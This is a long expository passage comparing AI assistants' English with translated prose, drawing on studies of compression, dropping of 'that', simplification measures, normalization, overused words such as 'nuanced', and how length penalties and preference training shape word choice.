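Explicitation is easier to identify when a model translates, because there is a source to check. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe what language models add to translations, based on their work at the translation company Language Weaver. Some of the additions read very much like a chat assistant's replies. Asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one model explained that a numerical fraction needs no translation, then offered a way to write it out in Japanese.

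Other additions are only a word or two long. In one example, an English sentence mentions "the acceleration of its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation names North Korea. If the preceding text was about North Korea, this is a normal explicitation that a human translator might also have made. Otherwise, the model made up a fact. Vasileva and Sim classify the example as a hallucination and warn that it could be politically insensitive. In a set of 197 English–Italian segments, they used translators' comments to find 22 with extra content. They built this set to study small, plausible additions, so 22 in 197 is not a general error rate. They also note that some expansions are correct, such as spelling out an acronym, which makes the bad ones hard to detect automatically.

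### Fourteen models and a round trip through Japanese

Clark and colleagues offer more direct evidence about assistants' own English, and most of it points towards compression. They collected text from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine are large, recent assistants: four of Anthropic's Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are small open models, comprising the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the base, conversational (Instruct) and reasoning (Think) versions of Olmo 3 7B.

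The models wrote in three settings. All except the two base models held ten casual conversations, with another Claude model playing the user, on subjects such as learning the guitar or getting a dog. The nine large models also worked through five long coding sessions each, looking for bugs in real software and answering the owner's questions. All 14 models wrote persuasive essays on seven school assignments, 980 essays in total.

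For human comparison, Clark and colleagues used film and television subtitles for the conversations, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students on the same seven assignments. They counted features that earlier research had linked to difficult reading:

- word combinations that are rare or absent in a reference collection
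- long distances between grammatically related words
- stacks of three or more nouns
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "the time objection misunderstands"
- object relative clauses, such as "the house that the contractors built"

Object relatives are most directly relevant to explicitation because English lets a writer leave out the relative pronoun. For example, in one conversation Kimi K2.5 wrote "leave the job you hate" but could also have written "the job that you hate".

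All nine large models used rare word combinations more often than the students did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs normally used for living things. In conversation, most of the models also omitted the pronoun in object relative clauses more often than the subtitles do. Subtitles are an awkward standard for this, because film characters mostly speak in short sentences, while an assistant explaining whether to rent or buy a home may need more relative clauses of every kind.

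Comparing sentences with their paraphrases avoids this difficulty because the content stays the same. Clark and colleagues used a translation program, NLLB-200, to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have used it less and still expressed the same content. Japanese relative clauses have no relative pronoun, so the Japanese version doesn't record whether the English had "that". Whether "that" appears in the final English depends on the translation program's tendencies.

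Compared with these paraphrases, the large models generally used more object relatives without a pronoun and fewer with one. They also used more rare word pairs and, in most cases, more nouns as verbs and more inanimate subjects. The paraphrases are machine-translated English, so this comes close to directly testing whether assistant prose resembles translation. On relative pronouns, the large models are less explicit than a translated version of their own prose. Olohan's counts suggest the same contrast with human translations, in which the word "which" occurs about twice as often as in the originals (23,607 times against 11,201), although writers couldn't have omitted it every time.

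The round trip is an imperfect control because machine translation tends to replace rare wording with common wording, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the change may happen to any text. They don't describe a round trip for the human texts, which would have shown how much change is normal. But the round trip had little or no effect on text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model, as measured by rare word combinations and, for the most part, omitted pronouns. The translation program alone therefore can't explain why the large models' text changed so much more.

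Within the Olmo family, the effects were smallest in the base model, larger in Instruct and largest in Think, where they were as large as in the large assistants. This fits the idea that training for reasoning encourages compression, but the evidence is only suggestive. The base model wrote only essays, the setting where effects were smallest. Instruct and Think were also trained separately from the same base, so the three models aren't successive steps in one model's training.

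Clark and colleagues think the effects were smaller in the essays because each was a single reply, whereas long exchanges may require more compression. Register could also explain the smaller effects, since school essays require full, formal sentences, and the models probably learned that from other essays.

Newer models don't always write denser prose. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons on features linked to difficulty, and in eight of these the 95% intervals did not overlap. Earlier reading experiments predict that its prose should therefore be easier to read, but the study did not test this with human readers.

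### How "that" spreads information

People keep an optional "that" in some sentences and drop it in others. One explanation is uniform information density, the idea that speakers spread information fairly evenly over a sentence so that no part overloads the listener.

In the technical sense used here, a word with probability p in its context carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a less predictable word carries more. A word with a 1 in 8 chance of coming next carries 3 bits, and one with a 1 in 128 chance carries 7.

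Suppose, with invented probabilities for the sentence "The landlord confirmed (that) we owed nothing", that a clause follows "confirmed" a quarter of the time and something else, such as "the booking", follows the rest of the time. Half of the clauses begin with "that", and one in 16 has "we" as its subject. The probability of "that" after "confirmed" is then 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the probability of "we" after "that" is 1/16. Without "that", "we" both begins the clause and is its subject. The probability of a clause without "that" is also 1/8, so the probability of "we" after "confirmed" is 1/8 × 1/16 = 1/128. "Owed" and "nothing" have the same invented probabilities in both versions.

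| Version | "that" | "we" | "owed" | "nothing" | Total | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "that" | – | 7 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits | 5.3 bits |
| With "that" | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits | 4 bits |

Both versions carry 16 bits after "confirmed", but the longer one spreads them over four words instead of three, and its highest value is 5 bits instead of 7.

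After "I think", a reader already expects a clause, so "we" would be less surprising and "that" would help less. Clark and colleagues cite evidence that people include "that" more often when the words after it are harder to predict. On this account, always keeping or always dropping "that" makes some sentences longer or harder to read than they need to be.

### Training a model to drop "that"

Clark and colleagues suspect that models compress because developers reward them for correct answers and limit their length, but don't reward clarity. Testing this on large models during their training wasn't feasible, so they trained a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. A correct sentence in the right format earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty λ for each token. The instructions never asked for dense language.

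Most of the descriptions allowed a shorter and a longer correct wording, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". Some runs also had the usual penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If two wordings earn the same reward apart from length, the ideal result of training is

log [π(short) / π(long)] = log [π₀(short) / π₀(long)] + λΔ/β

where π₀ is the model before training, Δ is the number of tokens saved, and the logarithms are natural. In the experiment β was 0.04, and leaving out "that" saves one token. A penalty of 0.01 per token then multiplies the odds of the short wording by about 1.3, and a penalty of 0.1 multiplies them by about 12. A model that started out using each wording half the time would end up using the short one 56% of the time with the smaller penalty and 92% with the larger. If β is zero, the formula has no solution.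 Even a tiny penalty keeps favouring the short wording for as long as training continues.

The results broadly agree with this. When β was zero, every run with a length penalty came to choose the short wording almost every time, and the models left out "that" more than 98% of the time in the two constructions they were trained on. When β was 0.04, the preference rose more gradually as the penalty increased. Human writers choose between the wordings based on context, so the models trained with β at zero became less like human writers in this respect, although their sentences were still correct.

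The models also began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", which had not appeared in training. Of four unrelated constructions, only one changed, with "the old house's roof" replacing "the roof of the old house", and only when β was zero. The models did not start replacing "in order to" with "to". The learned behavior looks more like a habit of dropping "that", with a little compression elsewhere, than the tendency to compress information that Clark and colleagues describe.

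Clark and colleagues link compression to verifiable rewards, because human feedback has tended to favour longer answers. Their own experiment suggests the length penalty matters more. With neither a penalty nor β, some runs ended up always using the short wording and others never using it, so rewarding correct answers did not consistently favour either. Length penalties are also used on tasks without checkable answers, as in the Rufus-Air recipe.

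If a reward model instead gives slightly higher scores to longer answers, λ is in effect negative, and training favours the wording with "that". The same assistant could therefore become more explicit or more compressed, depending on whether its training rewards or penalises length. The experiment can't show how the makers of the large models balanced the two.

### Claudish

Programmers call the dense style of coding agents "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude Code. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as stating fairly complicated relationships very concisely, with compact technical expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". The expressions come from existing technical fields, but few readers know all of those fields.

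Claude Opus 5 produced a good example in one of Clark and colleagues' coding sessions: "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". Programmers call a failing test "red". A plain version would be:

> I ran every test of the program's behaviour on the original code and confirmed that each one failed, which shows that the tests detect the bug.

The plain version has 26 words, compared with nine in the original. It identifies who ran the tests, replaces "red" with "failed", specifies that "the original" means the original code, and explains why a failure was the desired result. Most of these changes would count as explicitation if a translator made them. Deng has built a program that translates Claudish for human readers.

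How much explanation readers need depends on what they already know. A programmer who had followed the session might find the nine words sufficient, while a colleague who joined later would have to work out the missing steps. Deng says that people who get used to the style can understand it immediately, and admits to picking up expressions such as "byte-identical" from it.

### Compressed sentences in long answers

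An assistant can compress its sentences and still explain too much. For example, a reply could leave out every optional "that" and still open by repeating the user's question. Clark and colleagues measured features within sentences and did not count connectives, hedges, announcements or restated questions.

Within sentences, the nine large assistants and Olmo Think mostly compress, though Opus 5.5 compresses less than Opus 5. The Llama models and Olmo Instruct stay closer to the students' essays in their word combinations and verbs, and change least in the round trip. None of this shows that any of the 14 models uses more optional words than people do, as it would if it resembled Olohan and Baker's translations. The evidence for explicitation concerns larger units. Language models add explanations when they translate. Preference training has also rewarded longer answers, which is much less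 direct evidence.

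## Simplification: narrower words, heavier sentences

Simplification means using more common words or easier grammar, so leaving out an optional "that", which only shortens a sentence, doesn't count. Most measures of simplification concern vocabulary variety, the share of content words, or sentence structure. Assistant prose is often simple by one measure and complex by another.

### Three measures on two sentences

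Here is an invented pair, with nine words in each sentence. The first is plain and the second is heavy on nouns:

> They shut the pool because its roof was leaking.

> The pool closure followed leaks in the pool roof.

The plain sentence never repeats a word, so its type-token ratio (different words divided by all words) is 9/9, or 1. The noun-heavy sentence uses "the" and "pool" twice each, so it has seven different words and a ratio of 7/9, or about 0.78.

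Lexical density is the share of words that are content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs) rather than grammatical words such as "the", "because" and "was". The plain sentence has four content words ("shut", "pool", "roof" and "leaking"), so its density is 44%. The noun-heavy one has six, counting "pool" twice, so its density is 67%.

Mean dependency distance is the average distance between each word and the word it depends on. In dependency grammar, every word except the main verb depends on one other word. In the plain sentence, for example, "the" depends on "pool" and "pool" depends on "shut". The distance is the difference between the two words' positions, so neighbours are 1 apart. The plain sentence has distances of 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 1 and 7, which average 19/8, or about 2.4. The 7 is the distance from "leaking" to "shut", the word it depends on. The noun-heavy sentence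 has distances of 2, 1, 1, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 4, which average 15/8, or about 1.9.

| Measure | Plain sentence | Noun-heavy sentence | Which is simpler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 1.00 | 0.78 | noun-heavy |
| Lexical density | 44% | 67% | plain |
| Mean dependency distance | 2.4 | 1.9 | noun-heavy |

The noun-heavy sentence is simpler by two of the three measures. Most people would probably still prefer to read the plain one, which also states the reason for the closure instead of leaving readers to infer it.

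Another problem is that type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep reusing words like "the" and gradually run out of new ones. Together the two sentences have 18 words, 13 of them different, so the ratio is 0.72, lower than for either sentence alone. Researchers therefore compare texts of equal length, or use a measure such as MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity), which is roughly the average number of words it takes for the ratio to drop to a fixed level.

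### What translators simplify

The classic evidence comes from English narrative prose. In *Core Patterns of Lexical Use in a Comparable Corpus*, Laviosa (1998) compared 14 translated books, mostly novels and short stories, with samples from 18 books originally written in English.

| Measure | Translated | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical density | 52.9% | 55.0% |
| High-frequency words, as a share of all words | 59.7% | 58.5% |
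| Share of the collection taken up by its most frequent words | 56.2% | 51.6% |
| Dictionary words among those most frequent words | 82 | 87 |
| Average sentence length | 24.1 words | 15.6 words |

The translators used slightly fewer content words, relied more on common words, and repeated a smaller set of favourite words. Laviosa had found the same patterns in translated newspaper articles. The differences are small, about two percentage points for lexical density, but they all fit the idea that translators simplify vocabulary.

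Sentence length does not consistently show simplification. The translated newspaper articles had shorter sentences than the originals. Laviosa expected the same of the translated books, but their sentences were longer. José Saramago's novel *The Stone Raft*, which averages about 53 words per sentence in English, explains some of the difference. Even without the three books with the longest sentences, the translations still average 18.6 words per sentence. Almost 90% of the translated text came from Romance languages, half of that from Portuguese, so the long sentences may well be interference from the source languages. Laviosa couldn't check this because the collection did not include the source texts.

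Later results depend heavily on the source language. Researchers compared Chinese fiction translated from six languages with original Chinese fiction. Lexical density, the share of content words, was lower in translations from English, French, German, Russian and Spanish, as Laviosa's results would suggest, but not in those from Japanese. Vocabulary, measured in blocks of 1,000 words to control for length, was more varied than in the originals rather than narrower for every source language except English, where there was no clear difference. Clauses were longer in the translations from the five European languages and shorter in those from Japanese.

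Direction matters too. Yao and Fan (2025), in *An entropy-based study of Simplification in ChatGPT translations*, cite a finding that English translated from French was simpler than original English, while French translated from English was more complex than original French, by the same measures. Their own study covers translations from Chinese into English by professionals, Google Translate and ChatGPT. They measured vocabulary by its entropy,

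H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the share of the text that word x takes up. Entropy is high when a text uses many different words about equally often, and low when a few words dominate. Yao and Fan applied the same formula to word classes as a measure of grammatical variety.

Compared with original English, the translations had simpler vocabulary in political and academic texts but not in fiction, and tended towards simpler grammar in all three. ChatGPT's vocabulary was more varied than Google Translate's. The political comparison is weak because the original texts are American State of the Union addresses and the translations are of the Chinese government's annual work reports. A president's speech and an administrative report would probably differ in vocabulary even without translation.

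### When a model translates

Models simplify sentence structure when they translate into Chinese, but less than people do. Jiang (2025), in *Does LLM translation align with translation universals?*, had OpenAI's o3-mini translate 799 English texts that volunteers had already translated for the website Yeeyan, and compared both sets of translations with 657 texts originally written in Chinese. All three collections covered the same 15 genres, from news reports to romance.

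| | Volunteers | o3-mini | Original Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean dependency distance, all texts | 2.55 | 3.17 | 3.68 |
| Academic writing | 2.87 | 3.44 | 3.94 |
| General fiction | 2.39 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| Humour | 2.31 | 2.94 | 3.17 |

These figures can't be compared directly with those for the pool sentences, because Jiang's worked example also counts the main verb's distance from the start of the sentence. The order is the same in all 15 genres, although in humour the gap between o3-mini and original Chinese could be due to chance. A second measure, the average number of grammatical steps between a word and the main verb, gives the same order.

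Jiang suggests that English structures, which tend to be less complex than Chinese ones, carry over into the translations. But Jiang also observes that o3-mini keeps the structure of the English more faithfully than the volunteers do. If interference were the main cause, o3-mini should therefore have had the shorter distances.

A simpler explanation is that the volunteers split long sentences. In one example, a volunteer turned a long English sentence about an article by Hillary Clinton into two Chinese sentences, with a mean distance of 2.94. The model kept it as one, with a mean distance of 4.12. Splitting a sentence removes some of its longest links. Professional translators might split sentences less, since Jiang notes that other researchers found greater complexity in professional translations of academic texts.

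Vocabulary shows a different pattern, at least in Dutch. In *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026) had four models translate 1,000 English sentences each from news, literature and poetry. One model, mBART, belongs to an older generation of translation models. The table gives the MTLD scores, where a higher score means more varied vocabulary.

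| | Human Dutch | mBART | Jamba 1.5 Large | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 103.2 | 97.2 | 103.9 | 100.8 | 104.2 |
| Literature | 131.4 | 117.0 | 127.0 | 127.6 | 132.5 |
| Poetry | 182.6 | 122.8 | 152.2 | 159.2 | 162.4 |

mBART has the narrowest vocabulary in every row, while the newer models are close to the human texts in news and literature. On type-token ratio, people still come out ahead of all four models in news but behind the three newer ones in literature. The improvement since mBART looks real, though one old model is a thin basis for a trend. The settings also differed. GPT-4o ran at a higher temperature than Jamba, which lets a model choose less likely words more often. This probably matters little, because Jamba ran at zero and still had the highest type-token ratio of the four models in both news and literature.

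Shterionov and colleagues acknowledge that the source texts may explain part of the large gap in poetry. The Dutch poems are originals, while the models were given human translations of them into English. A human translator working back into Dutch from the same English might also have used a narrower vocabulary than the poet, so the gap does not necessarily reflect a weakness of the models.

### Writing without a source text

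An assistant answering a question has nothing to translate, so its own writing is the more important test. To keep subject and register constant, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected 12,000 human-written English texts from academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave models about the first 500 words of each text and had them write 500 more. They then compared the models' continuations with what the human author had written next, keeping only the 8,290 texts that every model continued properly.

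The study tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, 8B and 70B. The tuned models received the text with an instruction to continue in the same style, tone and diction, while the base models received only the text.

The researchers counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, who uses the frequencies of such features to describe registers. They range from average word length to passives, hedges and types of clause. Two of them stood out in the tuned models:

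- Present participial clauses, which are built on an "-ing" verb, occurred at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o wrote, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."
- Nominalizations, or nouns made from verbs and adjectives, occurred at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. One sentence by the tuned Llama 3 70B contains "deforestation", "destruction", "pollution" and "consumption".

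The base Llama models used both at rates much closer to those of people. Larger tuned models did not write more like people than smaller ones did. GPT-4o used passives that don't name an agent, which are common in academic prose, about half as often as people did, so the tuned models were not more formal in every respect.

This is strong evidence that the noun-heavy style comes from post-training. The base and tuned models continued the same blogs, novels and scripts, so a shift to more formal kinds of text can't explain it here. But only the tuned models received an instruction, and that alone may be enough to bring out the assistant voice.

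When a model continues a text, it can copy the text's style, which makes the task easier than most real requests. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, avoided this by describing a situation and leaving the model to work out the appropriate register. They tested seven tuned open models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. All seven used more participial clauses and nominalizations than people in all five registers, except for the Qwen models in fiction. They also used longer words in every one. The experiment included no base models, so it supports the description of the style without showing what causes it.

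### Why nouns count against simplification

A nominalization packs a clause into a noun. "They destroyed the habitat" can become "habitat destruction", which drops the pronoun, the article and the past tense. Only half the words in the clause are content words, compared with both words in the noun phrase. The reader has to infer from context who destroyed the habitat and when. Participial clauses save words in a similar way. "Evading Show's heavy blows" has no subject, conjunction or tense, so the reader has to infer them from the rest of the sentence.

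Laviosa's translators used a larger share of grammatical words than writers of untranslated text. If instruction tuning simplified prose in the same way, it would lower the share of content words. But tuning greatly increases nominalizations, which suggests that it raises that share.

Nominalization counts measure lexical density only indirectly, but other results are consistent with them. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that scientific text by models has denser vocabulary and more complex syntax than human text, although the measured features explained only a small part of the difference between the two. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models have 14% more nouns than essays by people and half as many pronouns. Clark and colleagues found compressed sentences in the large assistants of late 2026, so the density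 is unlikely to have been limited to older models.

Dense prose can still have short dependencies, as the pool example shows, and an early version of ChatGPT seems to have written this way. In *Tracing Linguistic Footprints of ChatGPT Across Tasks, Domains and Personas*, Shaitarova, Bauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue, explain and create news, scientific and clinical texts in September 2023. Its sentences had shorter dependencies than human ones in both English and German, but readability formulas rated its English as harder than human English, especially in clinical texts. These formulas don't measure grammar. The best-known one lowers the score for more words per sentence and more syllables per word, so a text full of long nouns scores as difficult even if its sentence structure is simple.

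### Is the vocabulary narrower?

GPT-3.5's German was closer to what translation scholars would expect, with simpler vocabulary and less varied word endings than human German. This was despite Shaitarova and colleagues using a setting that discourages repeated words, which should have made the vocabulary more varied. The result fits the translation detector's German results, but neither finding can easily be generalized to English.

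The evidence for English conflicts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people use a larger vocabulary of both words and phrases than models do. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, against 870 times in the human collection. *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, however, reports much higher lexical diversity for models in one group of creative texts, with an average MTLD of 190.8 against 97.2 for people. The texts in that group were selected by their scores, which were middling for originality and low for effectiveness.

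Both results could be right, because MTLD measures variety within a text, while vocabulary size depends on the whole collection. A model could avoid repeating itself within each story and still use the same vocabulary in the next one. People have different vocabularies, so a collection written by many people contains more words even if each of them repeats a few favourite words.

The models also overuse different kinds of words from translators. Laviosa's translators relied on words that were already common. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" at more than 100 times the human rate. These words are fairly rare, so using them constantly makes a vocabulary more repetitive but not simpler.

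Of the three components, only lexical variety gives much support to the comparison with translation, and in English it does so only across many texts. Sentence structure provides no consistent pattern for comparison, since translators lengthen sentences in some genres and shorten them in others. Lexical density is the clearest mismatch, because translated prose usually has a smaller share of content words than original writing, while instruction tuning seems to raise that share in English.

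## Normalization and levelling out: whose norm, and how much variety?

Overusing words such as "tapestry" and "palpable" could make vocabulary more conventional, though not simpler, if readers expect good prose to contain them. This would be normalization, a term that covers both following a norm and exaggerating it. Both are easy to confuse with levelling out, in which texts become more alike.

### Three claims on invented numbers

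Suppose five people write laboratory reports with 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 passives per 1,000 words. The mean is 10. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 16, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 4. Three assistants then rewrite the reports.

| Writer | Passives per 1,000 words | Mean | Distance from human mean | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
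| Assistant A | 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 | 10 | 0 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Assistant B | 12, 16, 18, 20, 24 | 18 | 8/4 = 2 standard deviations | 16/16 = 1 |
| Assistant C | 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 18 | 8/4 = 2 standard deviations | 2/16 = 0.125 |

Assistant A brought each report halfway to the mean. The report with 16 passives, for example, went from 1.5 standard deviations above the mean to 0.75. The difference between the two means doesn't show this, because low reports moved up while high ones moved down. Researchers have to measure each text separately to show that texts move towards the average of their register.

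Assistant B overshot the average. Laboratory reports already contain more passives than most English, so adding more exaggerates the register. Assistant B's reports differ from one another as much as the originals did. Assistant C overshot by the same distance and also levelled the reports out, around a value that none of the five people reached. Less variety therefore doesn't show that texts have become typical.

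Levelling out can also mean that registers grow more alike, for example if translated novels and translated reports used similar numbers of passives. Fewer studies have examined levelling out than Baker's other features. *What transcends "translation universals" across time?* reports a notable tendency towards it in translated Chinese, based on a 20-million-word corpus covering five genres and four periods.

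### Words that translators don't think of

In 2002 Sonja Tirkkonen-Condit proposed the unique items hypothesis, which states that translations underuse words and structures of the target language that have no direct counterpart in the source language. If translators always normalized, they would instead overuse whatever is most typical of the target language.

These items needn't be rare. Finnish has everyday verbs such as *ehtiä* ("to have time to"), *jaksaa* ("to have the strength to") and *hennoa* ("to have the heart to"), and a suffix, *-kin*, that means roughly "also". *Unique items* (Tirkkonen-Condit, 2004) found verbs of this kind and two such suffixes less often in translated Finnish than in original Finnish. *Do unique items make themselves scarce in translated Finnish?* (Tirkkonen-Condit, 2005) found the same in a larger count of *-kin*, which covered 6.5 million words in five genres,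 from children's books to scientific prose.

The proposed reason is that nothing in the source text brings the item to mind. A translator can render "I'm too tired to walk" into Finnish almost word for word and may never think of *en jaksa kävellä*, "I don't have the strength to walk".

Kolehmainen (2013), in *Die Unikat-Hypothese der Translation*, describes an experiment by Pekka Kujamäki that shows this happening. Kujamäki took a Finnish text full of specialised words for snow and had native speakers translate it into German and English. Those languages lack equivalents, so the translators used more general expressions. Students then translated these versions back into Finnish, mostly choosing general words for snow although the specialised ones were available.

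The hypothesis has exceptions. Finnish suffixes such as *-han* are far more frequent in subtitles than it predicts, probably because they save space. English translations from Norwegian contain more progressives ("was walking") than original English does, although Norwegian has no such form. In *What is a unique item?*, Chesterman also objects that the concept is not well defined.

The same loss happens without translation. English has no direct counterpart to the French *chez* ("at the home of"), and Kolehmainen notes that French speakers in Ontario use it less in areas where English dominates. Kolehmainen concludes that the effect is a feature of multilingual communication in general.

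A multilingual model might therefore underuse unique items even if it translates nothing internally. The German models' unusual use of *auch* fits this. The closest evidence for Chinese concerns a structure it shares with English. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) counted a pattern of pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in "he was named", 175 times in human English, 10 times in human Chinese and 56 times in Chinese by Llama 3.1. Translations that overuse shared structures often underuse unique ones too, but these are separate patterns. A direct test would compare how often assistants and Finnish authors write *jaksaa*.

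If assistants do underuse such items, their Finnish is less typically Finnish, even if each sentence is standard. The hypothesis predicts nothing about English answers to English questions, so normalization in English needs different evidence.

### Six dimensions of style

Biber grouped features that tend to occur together into six dimensions. Texts with many uses of "you", for example, often also have short words and verbs such as "believe". The first dimension runs from "involved" texts, such as casual conversation, to "informational" ones, such as academic articles. The second separates stories from other writing. The third separates texts that rely on their setting, with words such as "here" and "now", from texts that spell out what they refer to.

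In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Jiří Milička and colleagues gave 16 models the first 500 words of contemporary British texts and compared each continuation with the human author's own. On each dimension, they divided the average gap by the standard error of the gap between the two halves of the human texts. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so these scores are larger than the same gaps measured in standard deviations. With 400 texts, for example, a score of 40 would equal 2 standard deviations.

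Most models moved texts towards the informational end of the first dimension, and all of them moved texts towards explicit reference on the third. They imitated storytelling quite well. The human writing also became more informational in the second half of each text, so comparing the models' output only with the opening would have exaggerated their shift.

The base version of Llama 3.1 produced continuations about as close to the original second halves as those were to the first halves. The tuned version failed on some texts, and those failures had nearly the same scores, around −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth, which concerns persuasion. This clustering resembles assistant C's, but it may reflect a few broken continuations more than a general tendency.

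GPT-3.5 overshot in fiction. Its news and academic texts scored much the same in chat mode as in completion mode, where the model simply continues a text. Its fiction, which already lay towards the opposite end of the first two dimensions, moved further in that direction in chat mode. However, both versions had been trained using human feedback, so this doesn't compare a base model with a tuned one.

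GPT-4.5 exaggerated the style of memoir when it continued one about hope. It wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and called it "brave, grounding, life-giving". Memoirs do contain such adjectives, but seldom so many in a row. The memoir's actual next lines are plain and a little repetitive, and Llama's are similar.

Part of the shift depends on the role a model is given. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, its style moved by a similar amount in every kind of text. Its style was then closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own under a one-line instruction. Varying the sampling randomness had no systematic effect.

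The shifts were much larger in Czech. Claude 3 Opus had the best combined score in Czech, about 40, which was roughly as bad as the worst results in English. No base model in the study worked properly in Czech, so it is unknown how much tuning contributed to the shifts there.

### Variety within a register

These scores measure average shifts, so they can't reveal levelling out. Nieth and colleagues also measured variety, by generating 600 texts per model for each register and comparing them with human texts in two ways.

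The first measure was a distance between collections that responds to differences in averages, in spread and in how features combine. Two human collections were at most about 0.0025 apart, and every model was further than that from the human collections in every register. Qwen models came closest in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Including up to three human examples in the prompt usually reduced the distance only a little.

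To measure variety, Nieth and colleagues scaled each of the 67 features to have a variance of 1 in the human texts, then added up the variances. The human total is therefore about 67, and dividing a model's total by it gives the model's average variance relative to the human texts. The models' texts generally varied less than human texts in how-to articles, fiction, news and academic writing, although Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B were within the human range for academic writing. In spoken conversation, the models' texts varied more.

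The conversation result contradicts the simple claim that assistants make everything uniform. A model could vary a lot without resembling real talk if it wrote some transcripts like film scripts and others like interviews, but we can't tell from the totals whether this happened.

The other four registers do fit levelling out, but the comparison is between each model and many human authors. A single novelist's stories would probably also vary less than stories by 600 people. Studies of translation usually compare many translators with many authors, so pooling texts from several models would be a closer equivalent. The comparison with one model is still relevant to readers, because millions of people use the same few assistants.

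Some registers also moved closer together. All seven models wrote less involved conversation than people do, and all except Apertus wrote academic prose that was more like storytelling. Each change weakens a feature that normally distinguishes its register.

### "Nuanced" and "underscore"

Overused words are hard to explain as normalization, because a word that people rarely use can hardly be a norm. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether the overuse comes from human feedback. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each version continue them.

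| Word | Base, per million words | Tuned, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The base version wrote about 2.3 million words, so its rate of 0.6 per million for "nuanced" means one or two occurrences. The rise is certainly large, but its exact size is uncertain. "Radar" has a different problem, because several abstracts were about radar and only the tuned version kept to the subject. Still, the tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base did, and 813 of those were also significantly more frequent than in the real second halves.

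To find out whether people like such words, Juzek and Ward used the tuned model to write many versions of the same abstracts. They removed versions containing words such as "delve" and "realm", which readers might recognise as signs of AI. From the rest, they chose 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They then asked 400 people from the Global South, where companies often recruit raters, which version they preferred.

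Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings left after excluding nearly half, mostly because participants failed attention checks. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, a real but very slight preference. When that version contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, they chose it only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Readers may have already learned to distrust the word, but Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only afterwards and say it needs more data.

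### How preference training narrows a choice

A slight preference can have large effects because of the way preference training works. Training raises the average value of r − β · log(π/π₀), the reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. If this quantity were higher for one wording than for another, moving a little probability to the first wording would raise the average further. In the ideal result it is therefore equal for all wordings, which gives

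π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

In words, each wording's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). DPO aims at the same result.

Suppose a model writes "important" with probability 0.6 and "crucial" with probability 0.4, and the reward for "important" is higher by 1. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the weight of "important" by exp(2), or about 7.4. The weights are then 0.6 × 7.4 = 4.4 for "important" and 0.4 for "crucial". Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08.

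| | "important" | "crucial" | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The variance of a choice between two wordings is the product of their probabilities. Here it falls from 0.24 to 0.076 and then to 0.012. A model trained to choose the better wording each time will almost always choose the same one, even if the raters did not dislike "crucial".

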